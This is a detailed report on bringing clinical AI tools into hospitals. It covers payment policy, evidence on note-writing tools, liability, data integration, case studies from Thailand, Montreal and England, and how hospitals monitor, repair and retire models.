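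AdvaMed (2026), the medical device makers' trade association, blames outdated Medicare laws for keeping AI software from patients. Medicare has 67 million enrollees, and other insurers often follow its decisions. AdvaMed complains that the agency that runs Medicare has asked for comments on digital medicine for eight years and done little. It also wants doctors' fees to reflect the value and cost of medical software. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) is warier of new billing codes, because somebody has to work out a price for each product.

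Members of both groups would gain from higher payments. Paying for each use also rewards hospitals for running the software whether or not it helps the patient. Medicare is testing an alternative called ACCESS, which pays clinicians for meeting targets for patients with chronic diseases, including when the clinicians use technology to meet them. The AAMC supports the idea but expects few clinicians to join, because the program broadly bars them from billing traditional Medicare separately for the same patients.

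### Note-writing tools: reported savings and trials

Savings in staff time are the main argument for AI note-writing tools, also called ambient scribes. According to Stanford HAI, 63% of hospitals that use Epic's record system have adopted one, and the company Abridge has grown from about 100 health systems to more than 150. The savings that companies and hospitals report are much larger than those in controlled studies:

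| Evidence | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's claim | DAX | 5 minutes saved per visit |
| Northwestern Medicine's report on frequent users | DAX | 24% less documentation time, 11.3 extra patients a month, 112% return on investment |
| Comparison with similar clinicians | DAX | 46 seconds saved per patient, but more record-keeping after hours |
| Randomized trial at UCLA | DAX | 1.7% less time in notes (plausible range: 9.4% less to 5.9% more) |
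| Randomized trial at UCLA | Nabla | 9.5% less time in notes (plausible range: 1.8% to 17.2% less) |

Northwestern's figures, which come from a press release, cover only physicians who used the tool in more than half of their visits. Doctors who find a tool useful will use it more, so this group probably benefited more than average. The UCLA trial, which Lobentanzer describes, randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of the tools or to their usual way of writing notes. Its results include doctors who rarely used the software. Physicians used the tools in only 30% to 34% of visits, and about 15% of those offered one never used it.

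Low use partly explains the small effects. If all of Nabla's 9.5% saving came from the third of visits in which doctors used it, the saving in those visits was nearly 30%. But for a hospital that pays for every doctor's license, the relevant figure is the average saving across all of them. MaineHealth reported that its doctors used their tool in 70% of visits, so a hospital that trains and supports its staff well may do better than UCLA.

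Before-and-after figures need similar care. In a study of 332 physicians who had access to Abridge, the average time per note fell by 57 seconds, from 5.1 to 4.2 minutes. But even at the end of the study, the tool wrote only 15% of the notes. If the average covers all notes, the tool would have had to save more than six minutes on each note it wrote to account for the whole drop. That is longer than the average note took before, so something else must have contributed.

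Doctors' impressions are also a poor guide to how much time is saved. In another study, 86.5% of 252 physicians thought they were spending less time on documentation, but their impressions had no clear relation to the measured change. Sharp HealthCare's widely quoted 83% reduction was in note-writing "effort", but it appears as a reduction in time in the summary of Stanford HAI's chapter.

A tool can be worth buying even if it saves little time. In a study of 48 Stanford physicians, users reported less burnout and a lower workload, and a hospital that keeps one doctor from resigning may save a lot of money. Sharp also reported that billable work per visit rose by 3.5% to 6%. The tool may have recorded work that doctors used to leave out, or made similar visits look more complicated. In either case, some of the financial return may come from insurers or patients paying more for the same care.

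### A worked example

Suppose a hospital is considering a note-writing tool for 100 doctors. All of the following figures are assumptions:

- The subscription costs $2,000 per doctor per year.
- Setup, training and checking cost another $50,000 a year.
- Each doctor has 3,000 visits a year and uses the tool in a third of them.
- An hour of a doctor's time is worth $150.

The total cost is $250,000 a year for 100,000 uses.

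| | 5 minutes saved per use | 1 minute saved per use |
|---|---|---|
| Hours saved per year | 8,333 | 1,667 |
| Value of that time | $1,250,000 | $250,000 |
| Value minus cost | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The tool looks like an excellent investment with the company's figure for time saved, but the hospital only just breaks even with a saving closer to the measured ones. Even that result is theoretical, because saving one minute per use gives each doctor about four minutes per working day, too little to see another patient. If an extra visit brings in $100 after other costs, the hospital needs 2,500 extra visits a year, or 25 per doctor, to recover what it pays for the tool.

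The tool's value depends as much on how often doctors use it as on how much time it saves. If doctors used it in two-thirds of their visits, its value would double while the subscription price stayed the same. The hospital could therefore ask to pay per use at first, or start with the doctors who spend longest on their notes, since Lobentanzer cites evidence that they save the most time.

### Why these tools spread faster than diagnostic models

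Note-writing tools generally don't count as medical devices, so a company can sell one without waiting for FDA authorization. A hospital can try one with 20 doctors for a month and cancel if the doctors dislike it. The doctor who reads the draft was at the visit, so they can catch many of its mistakes. The hospital also doesn't need a new billing code, since it already bills for the visit.

A diagnostic model is harder to sell than a note-writing tool because its benefits often go to someone other than the buyer. If the model detects a weak heart early, the patient may avoid a hospital admission three years later. The hospital pays for the software and the follow-up tests now, but the insurer keeps most of the later saving. Staff also have to respond to the model's findings, whereas a note-writing tool takes over work they were already doing.

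Note-writing tools can still cause harm. A draft can leave out an allergy or include an examination that never took place, and the next doctor may rely on it. UCLA's doctors reported occasional errors that mattered clinically, and correcting them used up some of the time saved.

### The advantage of the EHR company

An EHR company has advantages over other sellers. Its software already holds the patient data, and its models can show their output on the screens that staff use all day. The hospital has already signed a contract with the company and completed a security review. A start-up has to arrange all of this, and may depend on the EHR company for access to the data its model needs.

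The crowded market makes a bundle of models more attractive. Most companies with FDA-authorized AI devices have only one or two, according to Stanford HAI, and the AAMC complains of numerous costly, specialized tools that don't work well together. A hospital that needs ten models may prefer to buy them all from one supplier rather than sign ten contracts, even if some of the models are worse.

The EHR company can also copy successful products. In August 2025 Epic announced its own note-writing tool, which competes with other companies' tools that run inside its record system. Epic can spread the development cost over hundreds of hospitals and include the tool in a larger contract, which a company with a single product can't do.

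Bundled models can also bypass the purchasing committee, because they may arrive in a software update at no extra charge. The hospital still pays for staff time if nurses spend 20 hours a day checking a bundled sepsis model's alerts. A committee should test bundled models as strictly as any other, ideally by running them silently on the same patients as a competitor's model. If the competitor's model catches only a few more cases, the cost of connecting it may outweigh the benefit.

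### Liability and contracts

If a hospital's model fails to flag a patient with sepsis and the patient dies, the family could sue the nurse, the doctor, the hospital and the company that sold it the model. The nurse may have relied on the absence of an alert, the doctor may have missed other signs, the hospital may have raised the threshold to reduce false alarms, and the company may have released an update that made the model worse.

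In US malpractice cases, courts generally ask whether the doctor acted as a reasonably careful doctor would have. A doctor can therefore face a claim for following a model's bad recommendation or for ignoring a good one. Hospitals can be liable for their employees' mistakes and for carelessness in choosing or maintaining equipment. Patients can sue the maker of a defective product, but courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. Federal law blocks many such claims against devices with premarket approval, but usually not against those with 510(k) clearance, which most AI devices have.

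The AAMC says that case law hasn't clearly established how courts would assign liability when AI is involved. It suggests that states could divide fault among developers, EHR companies and health care providers, as happens in aviation when automation fails.

Until the law is clearer, much depends on the contract. Companies' standard terms often make the clinician responsible for every decision and cap what the company would pay. If the cap is one year's fees of $250,000 and a court awards a family $5 million, the hospital or its insurer could have to cover most of the rest. A hospital should try to negotiate:

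- **Indemnity.** The company pays for claims that result from defects in its software, with a cap high enough to cover a serious injury.
- **Updates.** The company gives notice of each change and lets the hospital test the new version or keep the old one for a time.
- **Reporting.** The company tells all its customers promptly when one of them finds a dangerous fault.
- **Testing and data.** The hospital can save the model's scores, test them against outcomes and publish the results. The company can use patient data only for purposes the contract names.
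- **Exit.** The hospital can leave without penalty if the model misses an agreed standard on local patients, and it keeps its records.

A large hospital group can insist on more of these terms than a small rural hospital can. Small hospitals could negotiate together, or use a contract that a larger hospital has already negotiated.

### The October 2026 comments on responsibility

Health care provider associations also urged the FDA in October 2026 to hold developers responsible for generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools, Vaidya reports. Their comments were among more than 500 on the FDA's discussion paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. ATA Action, a telemedicine group, also called for manufacturer accountability (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

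The MGMA, an association of medical practices, had made a similar request to the US health department earlier in the year. It said that policies should not shift liability onto practices for technology developed elsewhere, according to AuntMinnie's *MGMA urges HHS to establish guardrails for AI adoption*.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, AI developers and health systems, wants the FDA to match its requirements to each product's risk. In its view, that risk depends partly on whether a person reviews the output before it affects care, and how qualified that person is. It also objects to treating a product as riskier simply because patients use it directly. In an earlier FDA consultation, in 2025, device makers resisted new duties, arguing that existing controls were enough to monitor AI devices after sale, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use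 existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Medical groups said that manufacturers were responsible for reporting problems (Healthcare Dive covered both sides).

The main disagreement is over how much a doctor's review should count. If it lowers a product's risk rating, the company may need less evidence, and more of the responsibility falls on the doctor. But in the mammogram experiment described earlier, even very experienced radiologists often accepted wrong suggestions. A company that wants credit for human review should have to show that reviewers reliably catch its product's mistakes.

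Responsibility also has to be divided among developers. The FDA's paper raises the possibility that a company could file information about a general-purpose model that device makers could refer to. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the device makers would still be responsible for demonstrating safety and effectiveness, even if they can't see how that company trained its model.

The providers' argument is strongest for faults that only the maker can find or fix, such as gaps in the training data. It is weaker when a hospital changes the threshold, ignores a warning or uses the model on patients it wasn't designed for. Even if the FDA accepts the argument, the agency can decide only what companies must prove and report. State law governs most malpractice cases, so doctors could still face lawsuits over these tools.

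## Installing a model in a hospital's systems and routines

After signing a contract, a hospital has to connect the model to its computer systems and decide who will see the output and what they will do about it. An accurate model can fail at this stage because its data arrive late or in the wrong units, or because nobody has time to respond.

### Matching the model's inputs to local records

Many hospital systems exchange results as messages in a format called HL7 Version 2, which *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (2026) describes as one of the oldest and most widely used in health care. When the laboratory finishes a test, its system sends the EHR a message with the patient's number, a test code, the result, the unit and the time. Many EHRs also support FHIR, a newer standard that lets other software request a specific item, such as a patient's latest blood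 pressure.

These standards specify the layout of the data more than its content. Someone who knows the local records therefore has to find each of the model's inputs and check its code, unit and timing, as with research data.

Suppose a hospital installs a sepsis model that raises an alert when the estimated risk reaches 10%. A 70-year-old woman in the emergency department has a first lactate result of 1.5 mmol/L, which is normal. A nurse takes a second sample at 15:00, and the true result is 4.0. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that nothing else about her changes and that the model calculates:

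Risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), where x = −3.2 + 0.6 × (lactate − 1)

| What happens to the second result | Lactate value the model uses | Estimated risk | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| It arrives correctly | 4.0 | 20% | Yes |
| The message is an hour late | 1.5, from the first sample | 5% | An hour late |
| It comes from a bedside device whose code nobody mapped | 1.5, from the first sample | 5% | No |
| The laboratory reports it in mg/dL and nobody converts it | 36 | Almost 100% | Yes, as for most patients with a lactate result |

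The unit error is the easiest to notice because it would set off many alerts on the ward. The unmapped code is more dangerous because the model keeps producing believable scores, and staff have no reason to suspect it is using an old result.

The meaning of a missing value can also change. In the training data, a patient without a lactate result was usually one whose doctor saw no need for the test, so the model may have learned to treat a missing result as a good sign. If the connection to the laboratory fails, results for very sick patients will be missing too, and the model would then underestimate their risk.

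The hospital can catch many of these faults during silent running by comparing how often each input is present in the live data and in the training data. If 60% of patients had a lactate result in training and only 20% do now, the connection is probably faulty. The hospital can also check a few real patients by hand, comparing what the model received with what the nurse saw on the screen. Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, describes a survey in which 93% of health systems had deployed AI but fewer than half had a dedicated data environment for testing it.

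### Connecting to the image archive

Scanners send their images to an archive called a PACS (picture archiving and communication system). The images carry labels in a standard format, DICOM, that identify the patient, the machine and the type of scan. One examination can contain several series, such as CT images taken before and after an injection of dye. A routing program uses the labels to select which series to send to which model.

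If a technician picks the wrong scan type from a menu, the routing program may skip the examination or send the model images it can't interpret. The radiologist may also never see a result that reaches the archive ten minutes after the report is signed. The hospital should therefore measure the whole delay, from the last image to the result on the screen, since the model's calculation may take only a few seconds of that.

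### Security, display and responsibility

The hospital's security team needs to know where patient data go, who at the company can log in and what happens during an outage. A model that runs on the hospital's own computers keeps the data inside the building, but somebody has to maintain the equipment. A model in the company's cloud needs less local hardware but stops working when the internet connection fails. In either case, the screen should show clearly when no score is available, because staff can mistake a blank space for a low risk.

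The way an alert is displayed should depend on its urgency. A pop-up that a doctor has to close interrupts other work, so it suits rare emergencies. An extra column in the patient list interrupts nobody, but it works only if someone is assigned to check it. For each alert, the hospital should name the role that responds, the time allowed and the person who takes over at night. "The ward team" is not specific enough, because each member may assume that another has responded.

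Stanford Hospital sends its deterioration alerts to a patient's doctors and nurses together, who are then meant to discuss the patient (Armitage, 2024, *How AI improves physician and nurse collaboration*). Becker's Hospital Review's *AI boosts physician, nurse collaboration at Stanford* reports a 10.4% decline in events such as emergency calls and transfers to intensive care among 963 patients close to the alert threshold. The comparison wasn't randomized, and patients far above the threshold may have benefited more or less. The example is still useful because the hospital designed the response along with the alert.

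Staff need to learn what the model is for, which patients it doesn't suit and what to do when they disagree with its output. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) reports that the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, asks hospitals seeking one of its certifications to show that they train staff on AI tools. A single session at launch won't reach temporary nurses who start later, so the instructions should also be available next to the output.

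### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Google's screening program in Thailand is the best-known example of an accurate model used in difficult working conditions. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if doctors don't catch the damage early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and about 200 retina specialists, and its health ministry wanted to screen 60% of those patients each year. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere. Results could take up to ten weeks, whereas Google's model could produce them in minutes.

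The ministry had good reason to expect the model to work. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested it on 25,326 images from Thailand's own screening program. For disease that needed a referral, the model had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96%, compared with 74% and 98% for the human graders. However, the test included only images that were clear enough to grade, so it couldn't show how many patients would get no result.

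Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. In the first six months, the model rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Most of the clinics had no room they could darken, so patients' pupils stayed small and the photographs came out dim. Nurses retook images, sometimes of eyes they thought looked healthy.

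Under the study's rules, a patient with an ungradable image had to see an eye specialist, which could mean losing a day's work and traveling to another hospital. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they didn't want to cause this trouble for nothing.

The clinics also had to send each image over the internet to get a result. Where the connection was slow, an upload took 60 to 90 seconds and the line of patients grew. At one clinic, a two-hour outage cut the number of people screened that day from about 200 to 100.

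Rejecting unclear images was a reasonable safety rule, because a model that grades a dark photograph may miss serious eye disease. But the rule meant that patients could be sent for another visit just because their photograph was poor. Google later changed the procedure so that specialists could review ungradable images with the patient's records before deciding whether a visit was necessary. Better lighting, or software that stores images until the connection returns, would also have helped, and neither requires a more accurate model.

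The model itself did well in live use. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 Thai patients from December 2018 to March 2020, a period that overlaps with the fieldwork. The model was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. Specialists checked every image as a precaution, so the study didn't test what would happen without them. Clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, some for ungradable images or poor eyesight and others for signs of disease.

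Hekler and Buettner describe the system as now expanding in low- and middle-income countries, with European approval but no FDA authorization. In October 2024 Google announced that it had licensed the model to partners in Thailand and India, which planned to provide a combined 6 million free screenings over ten years. The share of images that Thai clinics now reject and the share of referred patients who reach a specialist would be better evidence than this target that the early problems are over.

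### PACS-AI: a shared route for academic models

University researchers who want to try a model in a hospital usually have to build their own connection to its image archive. PACS-AI, a free, open-source platform developed in Canada, lets several models share one connection. Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, describe how it handles a scan:

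1. The platform checks the hospital's archive for new examinations, usually every 60 seconds.
2. It reads the labels, and copies suitable examinations to a local store once scanning is complete.
3. Rules set by the hospital select the models to run, based on the type of scan, the site and the patient's consent.
4. Each model runs in a container, a package that includes the exact software it needs. Images stay inside the hospital.
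5. The platform writes the result back to the archive. Doctors see it in an image viewer and can rate it.

The main installation is at the Montreal Heart Institute, where the models analyze angiograms, X-ray videos of the heart's arteries. One model, CathEF, estimates how well the heart's main pumping chamber is working. Doctors normally measure this with an ultrasound scan, which often isn't available during the procedure. In a prospective test on 207 patients at two hospitals, CathEF had an AUROC of 0.90 for detecting seriously reduced function.

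Between June 6 and July 22, 2026, the platform received 413 angiogram examinations and created 607 jobs, each pairing an examination with a model. It completed 515 jobs, and the other 92 all failed because the examination contained no series of the type the model needed. These failures were correct if the patients had no diagnostic angiogram, but a fault if the angiogram was there under an unexpected label. Kadoury and colleagues don't say how many failures were of each kind, but a hospital could estimate this by opening a sample of the failed cases.

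The platform's list of examinations shows the reason for each failure, so doctors can distinguish a patient with a normal result from one whose scan no model has analyzed.

The Montreal installation has 25 users. Over six months, the number of procedures in which doctors looked at a result rose from about 50 to 110 a month. At the rate recorded in June and July, the hospital performs about 260 such procedures a month, so doctors were probably consulting the models in fewer than half of them.

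Doctors gave 638 ratings over 13 weeks, 78.1% of them positive. The most common complaint, in 41 of the 140 negative ratings, was that the model had missed an important finding. Another 19 concerned the wrong series or the wrong side of the body, which may be as much a routing fault as a model fault. The 78.1% doesn't measure accuracy, because the ratings covered only 14.9% of reports and doctors were more likely to review cases that had been flagged or that looked wrong.

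Kadoury and colleagues also found faults that a published paper wouldn't reveal. Some models for heart ultrasound wouldn't install because files were missing, and the documentation for another model listed the wrong type of scan. The same model could give different results with different versions of PyTorch, a common programming library, because the versions processed images differently. The team now ships each model with ten test examinations, and a hospital has to reproduce the original results before using the model.

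Sharing a platform makes the next model much easier to add. The team added DeepRV, which assesses the right side of the heart from the same videos, by changing the configuration. DeepRV's results also show why a platform that makes installation easy needs a strict standard for which models go on it. DeepRV had an AUROC of 0.83 in 82 patients with a severe type of heart attack, but Kadoury and colleagues also list 0.65 for such heart attacks overall, and 0.55 when the blockage was in the right coronary artery. Damage to the right side of the heart is a particular concern in patients with that blockage.

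The platform's reach is still limited. Kadoury and colleagues count six hospitals, but one of them, Polytechnique Montréal, is an engineering school. Only Montreal and Ottawa run models on new patients as part of care, while the other four sites mainly analyze old scans. Each site needs its own connection to the archive and a graphics processor with at least 48 GB of memory. Using open-source software doesn't exempt a hospital from privacy, security or device rules. The team hasn't measured whether patients do better when hospitals use the platform.

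Kadoury and colleagues, who built the platform, conclude that missing infrastructure held models back more than poor performance did. But when Poon, Lemak and colleagues (2025) surveyed 43 US health systems for *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, 77% named immature AI tools as a barrier, a larger share than named cost or uncertain regulation. The two views may be compatible, since a health system might call an accurate tool immature if it doesn't work with the hospital's archive.

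### England's chest imaging program

England tried to install imaging AI in many hospitals at once. In 2023 the National Health Service (NHS) set aside £21 million for software to help read chest X-rays and CT scans, mainly to speed up the diagnosis of lung cancer. Twelve regional imaging networks, covering 66 hospital trusts, were to choose and install the products. (A trust is an organization that runs one or more hospitals.)

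Ramsay, Fulop and colleagues (2025) evaluated the program in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics in NHS services in England*. Contracting took 4 to 10 months longer than planned. In June 2025, 18 months after the contracts were due to be complete, 23 of the 66 trusts were still not using the software in patient care.

Local staff had to assess large amounts of technical information from suppliers while doing their usual jobs. The software then had to work with old computer systems that differed between trusts. Some clinicians were skeptical or unsure who would be accountable for decisions made with AI. Projects went better where a trust had a dedicated project manager and where networks shared expertise.

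Funding and national support weren't enough to get the software running at every trust, though two-thirds succeeded. A delay can be worthwhile if it is spent checking the product. The evaluation covered only purchase and early installation, so it can't show whether patients were diagnosed sooner.

An earlier NHS project with stroke software had more visible results. The Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026) reports that across 26 hospitals, the share of stroke patients who had a clot removed doubled after the software was introduced. Clot removal was also becoming more common at hospitals without the software, so the software can't account for the whole increase.

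Reports on clinical AI often quote a failure rate for pilot projects. These rates are hard to interpret without a full list of the pilots that started and a clear definition of failure. The Digital Medicine Society, for instance, relies on a single paper for its figure. The English program is more informative because it began with a known group of 66 trusts.

### Why some hospitals adopt AI and others don't

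A study in *Nature Health* by Yeon Mi Hwang and colleagues at Stanford examined the use of predictive AI at 3,560 US hospitals. The strongest predictor of use was a hospital's ability to exchange data with other organizations, according to Cytel's *What a New Study on AI Adoption in US Hospitals* (2026). Hospitals in areas with too few health workers were less likely to use predictive AI. Health AI Partnership's *The Landscape of AI Implementation in US Hospitals*, a summary of a talk by the researchers, reports that adoption is clustered in particular regions, so the areas with the greatest needs are less likely to benefit.

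The federal health technology office, ONC, divides data exchange into sending records, receiving them, finding them and integrating them into the hospital's own system. A hospital that can do all four has probably standardized many of its codes, which makes a model easier to connect, but it probably also has more engineers, more money and a newer EHR. Better exchange may be partly a sign of a well-equipped hospital, since a model that uses only the hospital's own records doesn't need data from elsewhere. Following hospitals before and after they improve their data exchange would help separate the effect of better exchange from the effect of these resources.

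In their 2025 survey, Richwine and colleagues found that, with other characteristics held equal, hospitals in a larger system were 24 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI than independent ones, and those with Epic were 21 points more likely than those with another EHR. Critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, were 8 points less likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI but about equally likely to use generative AI. One likely reason is that a tool that turns a conversation into a note needs much less structured data from the EHR than a risk model does.

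Small hospitals also spread fixed costs over fewer patients. If connecting and testing a model costs $100,000, a hospital with 40,000 admissions a year spends $2.50 per admission in the first year, while one with 1,000 spends $100. The smaller hospital may have two IT staff, who also maintain the printers and the network.

A small hospital may have too few cases to test the model. If it sees only 20 sepsis patients a year, a sensitivity of 80% measured over one year is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 56% to 94%. At night, one nurse may be responsible for the whole ward, with no rapid response team to receive the alerts designed for one.

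A small hospital doesn't necessarily lose much by waiting to install a model, since few models have been shown to improve patient outcomes. It loses more when the evidence for a model is strong, or when the model does something the hospital has no specialist for, such as screening for diabetic eye disease.

### What shared services can and can't fix

Small hospitals could share some of this work. A regional service could assess products, negotiate contracts, run the software and employ engineers that no single member could afford. It could also pool test results from similar hospitals, so that ten hospitals with 20 sepsis cases a year each would have 200 between them. The US government set up a precedent, the regional extension centers that helped medical practices adopt EHRs. Paige Nong, who studies how hospitals use AI, has pointed to them as a model, according to the Association of Health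 Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

Much of the work still has to happen locally. Each hospital has to confirm which code its laboratory uses for lactate, and errors in one member's data can go unnoticed in pooled results. A shared service can't add a second nurse to the night shift or shorten the drive to a specialist. England's imaging networks shared expertise but still had to deal with each trust's computer systems, and PACS-AI needs a new connection at every site.

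Some US states are spending money from the Rural Health Transformation Program, a five-year, $50 billion federal fund, on hospital technology. Panich (2026), in *Why A Rural Hospital’s First AI Project Should Be Simple*, advises rural hospitals to start with a task whose results staff can easily check, fix gaps in their data early and decide how they will measure success before switching anything on. Panich works for an AI company that could gain from such projects, but the advice is sound. A hospital that spends its first grant on a reliable laboratory connection can reuse that connection for the next model, even if the first model proves useless.

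## Checking a model after installation

A model that works well when a hospital installs it may work less well a year later, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

### Why a model that worked can stop working

FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists changes in clinical practice, patients, data inputs and infrastructure among the causes of declining performance. In a hospital, they might look like this:

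| Change | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Radiology buys a scanner that produces sharper images | The model mistakes fine detail for disease, and false alarms rise |
| Codes | The laboratory gives a new blood test a new code | The model treats the result as missing |
| Patients | A neighboring hospital closes its emergency department | The model meets kinds of patients who were rare in its training data |
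| Routines | Nurses start ordering a lactate test for everyone | Having had the test no longer means that a doctor was worried |
| Software | The AI or EHR company releases an update | Scores change overnight |

Some changes spoil a model's calibration but leave its AUROC about the same. If a new drug halves deaths from a disease, only 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% will die, but the sickest patients may still have the highest scores.

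### When the model changes the outcomes

The alerts can also change the outcomes that the hospital uses to judge the model. Suppose a model predicts which inpatients will deteriorate within a day. In a silent run on 1,000 patients, it flags 100, and 40 of them deteriorate. Of the 900 it doesn't flag, 10 deteriorate. Its sensitivity is 80% (40 of 50), and its positive predictive value is 40% (40 of 100).

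The hospital then turns on the alerts, and staff treat every flagged patient early. The next 1,000 patients are just like the first, but the model's measured accuracy now depends on how well the treatment works:

| Deteriorations that treatment prevents among flagged patients | Flagged patients who deteriorate | Unflagged patients who deteriorate | Measured sensitivity | Measured positive predictive value |
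|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 10 | 80% | 40% |
| Half | 20 | 10 | 67% | 20% |
| 90% | 4 | 10 | 29% | 4% |

The model is as good at finding patients in danger as it was before, but it looks worse because early treatment helped the patients it found. With the most effective treatment, the hospital might switch off a model that was helping to prevent 36 of 50 deteriorations.

Retraining on these records could harm patients. If treatment prevents half of the deteriorations, a retrained model would estimate the flagged patients' risk at 20% instead of 40%. With an alert threshold of 30%, staff would no longer get alerts for these patients and might no longer give them early treatment. Their risk would then return to 40%.

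Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. For example, a sepsis alert can prompt the cultures and antibiotics that define a sepsis case. With imaging models, the usual problem is missing information. If only flagged patients get a follow-up test, the hospital rarely learns which patients the model missed and can't calculate its sensitivity. Testing a small random sample of unflagged patients would help estimate it.

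The most reliable way to separate the model's accuracy from the effect of treatment is to hide the alerts for a small random group of patients, if an ethics committee agrees. In the example, about 40% of the flagged patients in that group would still deteriorate. But if the hospital hid 5% of alerts, it would need 20,000 patients to collect 100 hidden alerts. A cheaper but less certain method is to have clinicians review a sample of records and judge how sick each patient was when the alert appeared, without knowing what happened next.

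### A monitoring plan

The hospital should write its monitoring plan before staff see any alerts, so that it can learn what is normal while the model runs silently. For each prediction, the log should include the time, the model's version, the inputs as the model received them, the score, the threshold, whether staff saw an alert and what they did. The hospital can add the patient's outcome later.

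Keeping a log of other changes, such as new scanners and treatment guidelines, also helps. If alerts double on a Tuesday, the log may show that the laboratory replaced a machine on Monday.

The limits below are examples, and a hospital would set its own according to the harm a fault could do:

| Measure | When the hospital knows it | Review | Example of an alarm limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs, failed runs and delays | At once | Automatic, every hour | No scores for an hour, or an input missing twice as often as usual |
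| Share of patients flagged | Same day | Weekly | Outside the department's normal range |
| Share of alerts that staff answer | Within days | Monthly | Staff answer fewer than half on time |
| Positive predictive value | Days to weeks | Monthly | Below the minimum set before launch |
| Sensitivity, calibration and results by patient group | Usually months | Quarterly, if there are enough cases | Clearly worse than in local validation |
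| Patient outcomes and harms | Months to years | Yearly, and after any serious incident | More harm than the hospital agreed to accept |

Harms include more than deaths and complications. MedTech Dive reports that the patient advocate Andrea Downing, in comments to the FDA, asked for evaluations to consider extra appointments, delays, distress and confusion about the AI's role. A hospital can count extra appointments from its own records, but it has to ask patients about confusion.

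Alarm limits for the number of patients a model flags have to allow for chance. Suppose a model normally flags 350 of 3,500 patients a week, or 10%. The standard deviation, a measure of how much that count varies by chance, is about 18. An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off below about 297 flags or above about 403.

A limit of two standard deviations would catch smaller changes but also cause many more false alarms. In the 2025 hospital survey that Richwine and colleagues analyzed, hospitals that use AI reported about nine uses on average. If a hospital had one model for each use and checked six measures per model every week, it would make about 2,800 checks a year. Chance alone would cause about 130 false alarms a year at two standard deviations, compared with about eight at three. Real numbers also vary with weekends and flu seasons, so the hospital should test each limit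 on data from its own past weeks.

The metrics available immediately are useful warnings, but they don't measure accuracy. A change in the inputs may be harmless, and a new treatment can make predictions wrong without changing any input.

### How many cases it takes to detect a decline

Suppose a hospital knows that its sepsis model's sensitivity was 80% and wants to detect a fall to 70%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. The approximate number of sepsis cases it needs is:

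Cases = [(1.645 × √(old × (1 − old)) + 0.84 × √(new × (1 − new))) ÷ (old − new)]²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and 80%. With an old sensitivity of 0.8 and a new one of 0.7, the part inside the square brackets is about 10.4, so the hospital needs about 110 cases. The time this takes depends on how many sepsis patients it treats:

| Fall in sensitivity | Cases needed | Time with 300 cases a year | Time with 20 cases a year |
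|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | About 30 | 5 weeks | 18 months |
| 80% to 70% | About 110 | 4 to 5 months | 5½ years |
| 80% to 75% | About 420 | 17 months | 21 years |

By the time the larger hospital has its 110 cases, the model will have missed about 11 more patients than it would have before the decline. The table also understates the number of cases needed, because it treats the original 80% as exact. If the hospital has to estimate both figures from samples, it needs about 230 cases from before the change and 230 from after it to detect the fall to 70%.

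Small hospitals therefore can't rely on sensitivity to warn them of a problem. They can still check the model's inputs and the number of flags it raises, and have a clinician review every missed case.

### Switching off, repairing and retiring a model

The plan should also name the people who can stop the model. Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient safety nonprofit ECRI, wants hospitals to decide this before they introduce a tool, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). The article distinguishes between overriding the model immediately, suspending it across a unit and deciding that it is safe to restart.

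The clinician treating a patient should be able to override the model. The senior nurse or doctor on duty should be able to suspend it at any hour without waiting for a meeting. Restarting it should require agreement from clinical and technical staff who have seen evidence that the fault is gone.

Staff also need a way to work without the model. If a hospital suspends a sepsis alert, nurses can go back to their usual checks. But a breast-screening program that uses AI to replace second readings would need radiologists for thousands of extra readings, so it should plan for this in advance.

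Once the model is off, or under closer supervision, the hospital can look for the smallest repair that works:

1. **Correct the inputs.** A new laboratory code may need only a new entry in a table.
2. **Change the threshold.** This can restore a manageable number of alerts if the model still ranks patients well.
3. **Recalibrate.** Adjusting the predicted risks to match current event rates takes much less data than training again.
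4. **Retrain.** If the model no longer ranks patients well, it may need recent examples. The hospital should run the new version silently alongside the old one before switching.
5. **Retire the model.** This makes sense if repairs fail, staff ignore the output, a better tool exists or nobody can afford to keep checking it.

Before recalibrating or retraining the model, the hospital has to rule out that deteriorations fell because staff acted on the alerts. With a commercial product, the hospital can usually make only the first two repairs itself.

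IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international group of regulators, treats retirement, or "sunsetting", as a separate step in a device's life. A hospital that retires a model has to remove it from screens and written procedures, tell the staff who relied on it, and keep the logs in case questions about a patient's care arise later.

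### How well hospitals check their models

In a 2025 analysis of survey data in *Health Affairs*, Nong and colleagues found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Of those, 61% had checked the models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals that built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger system were more likely to run these checks.

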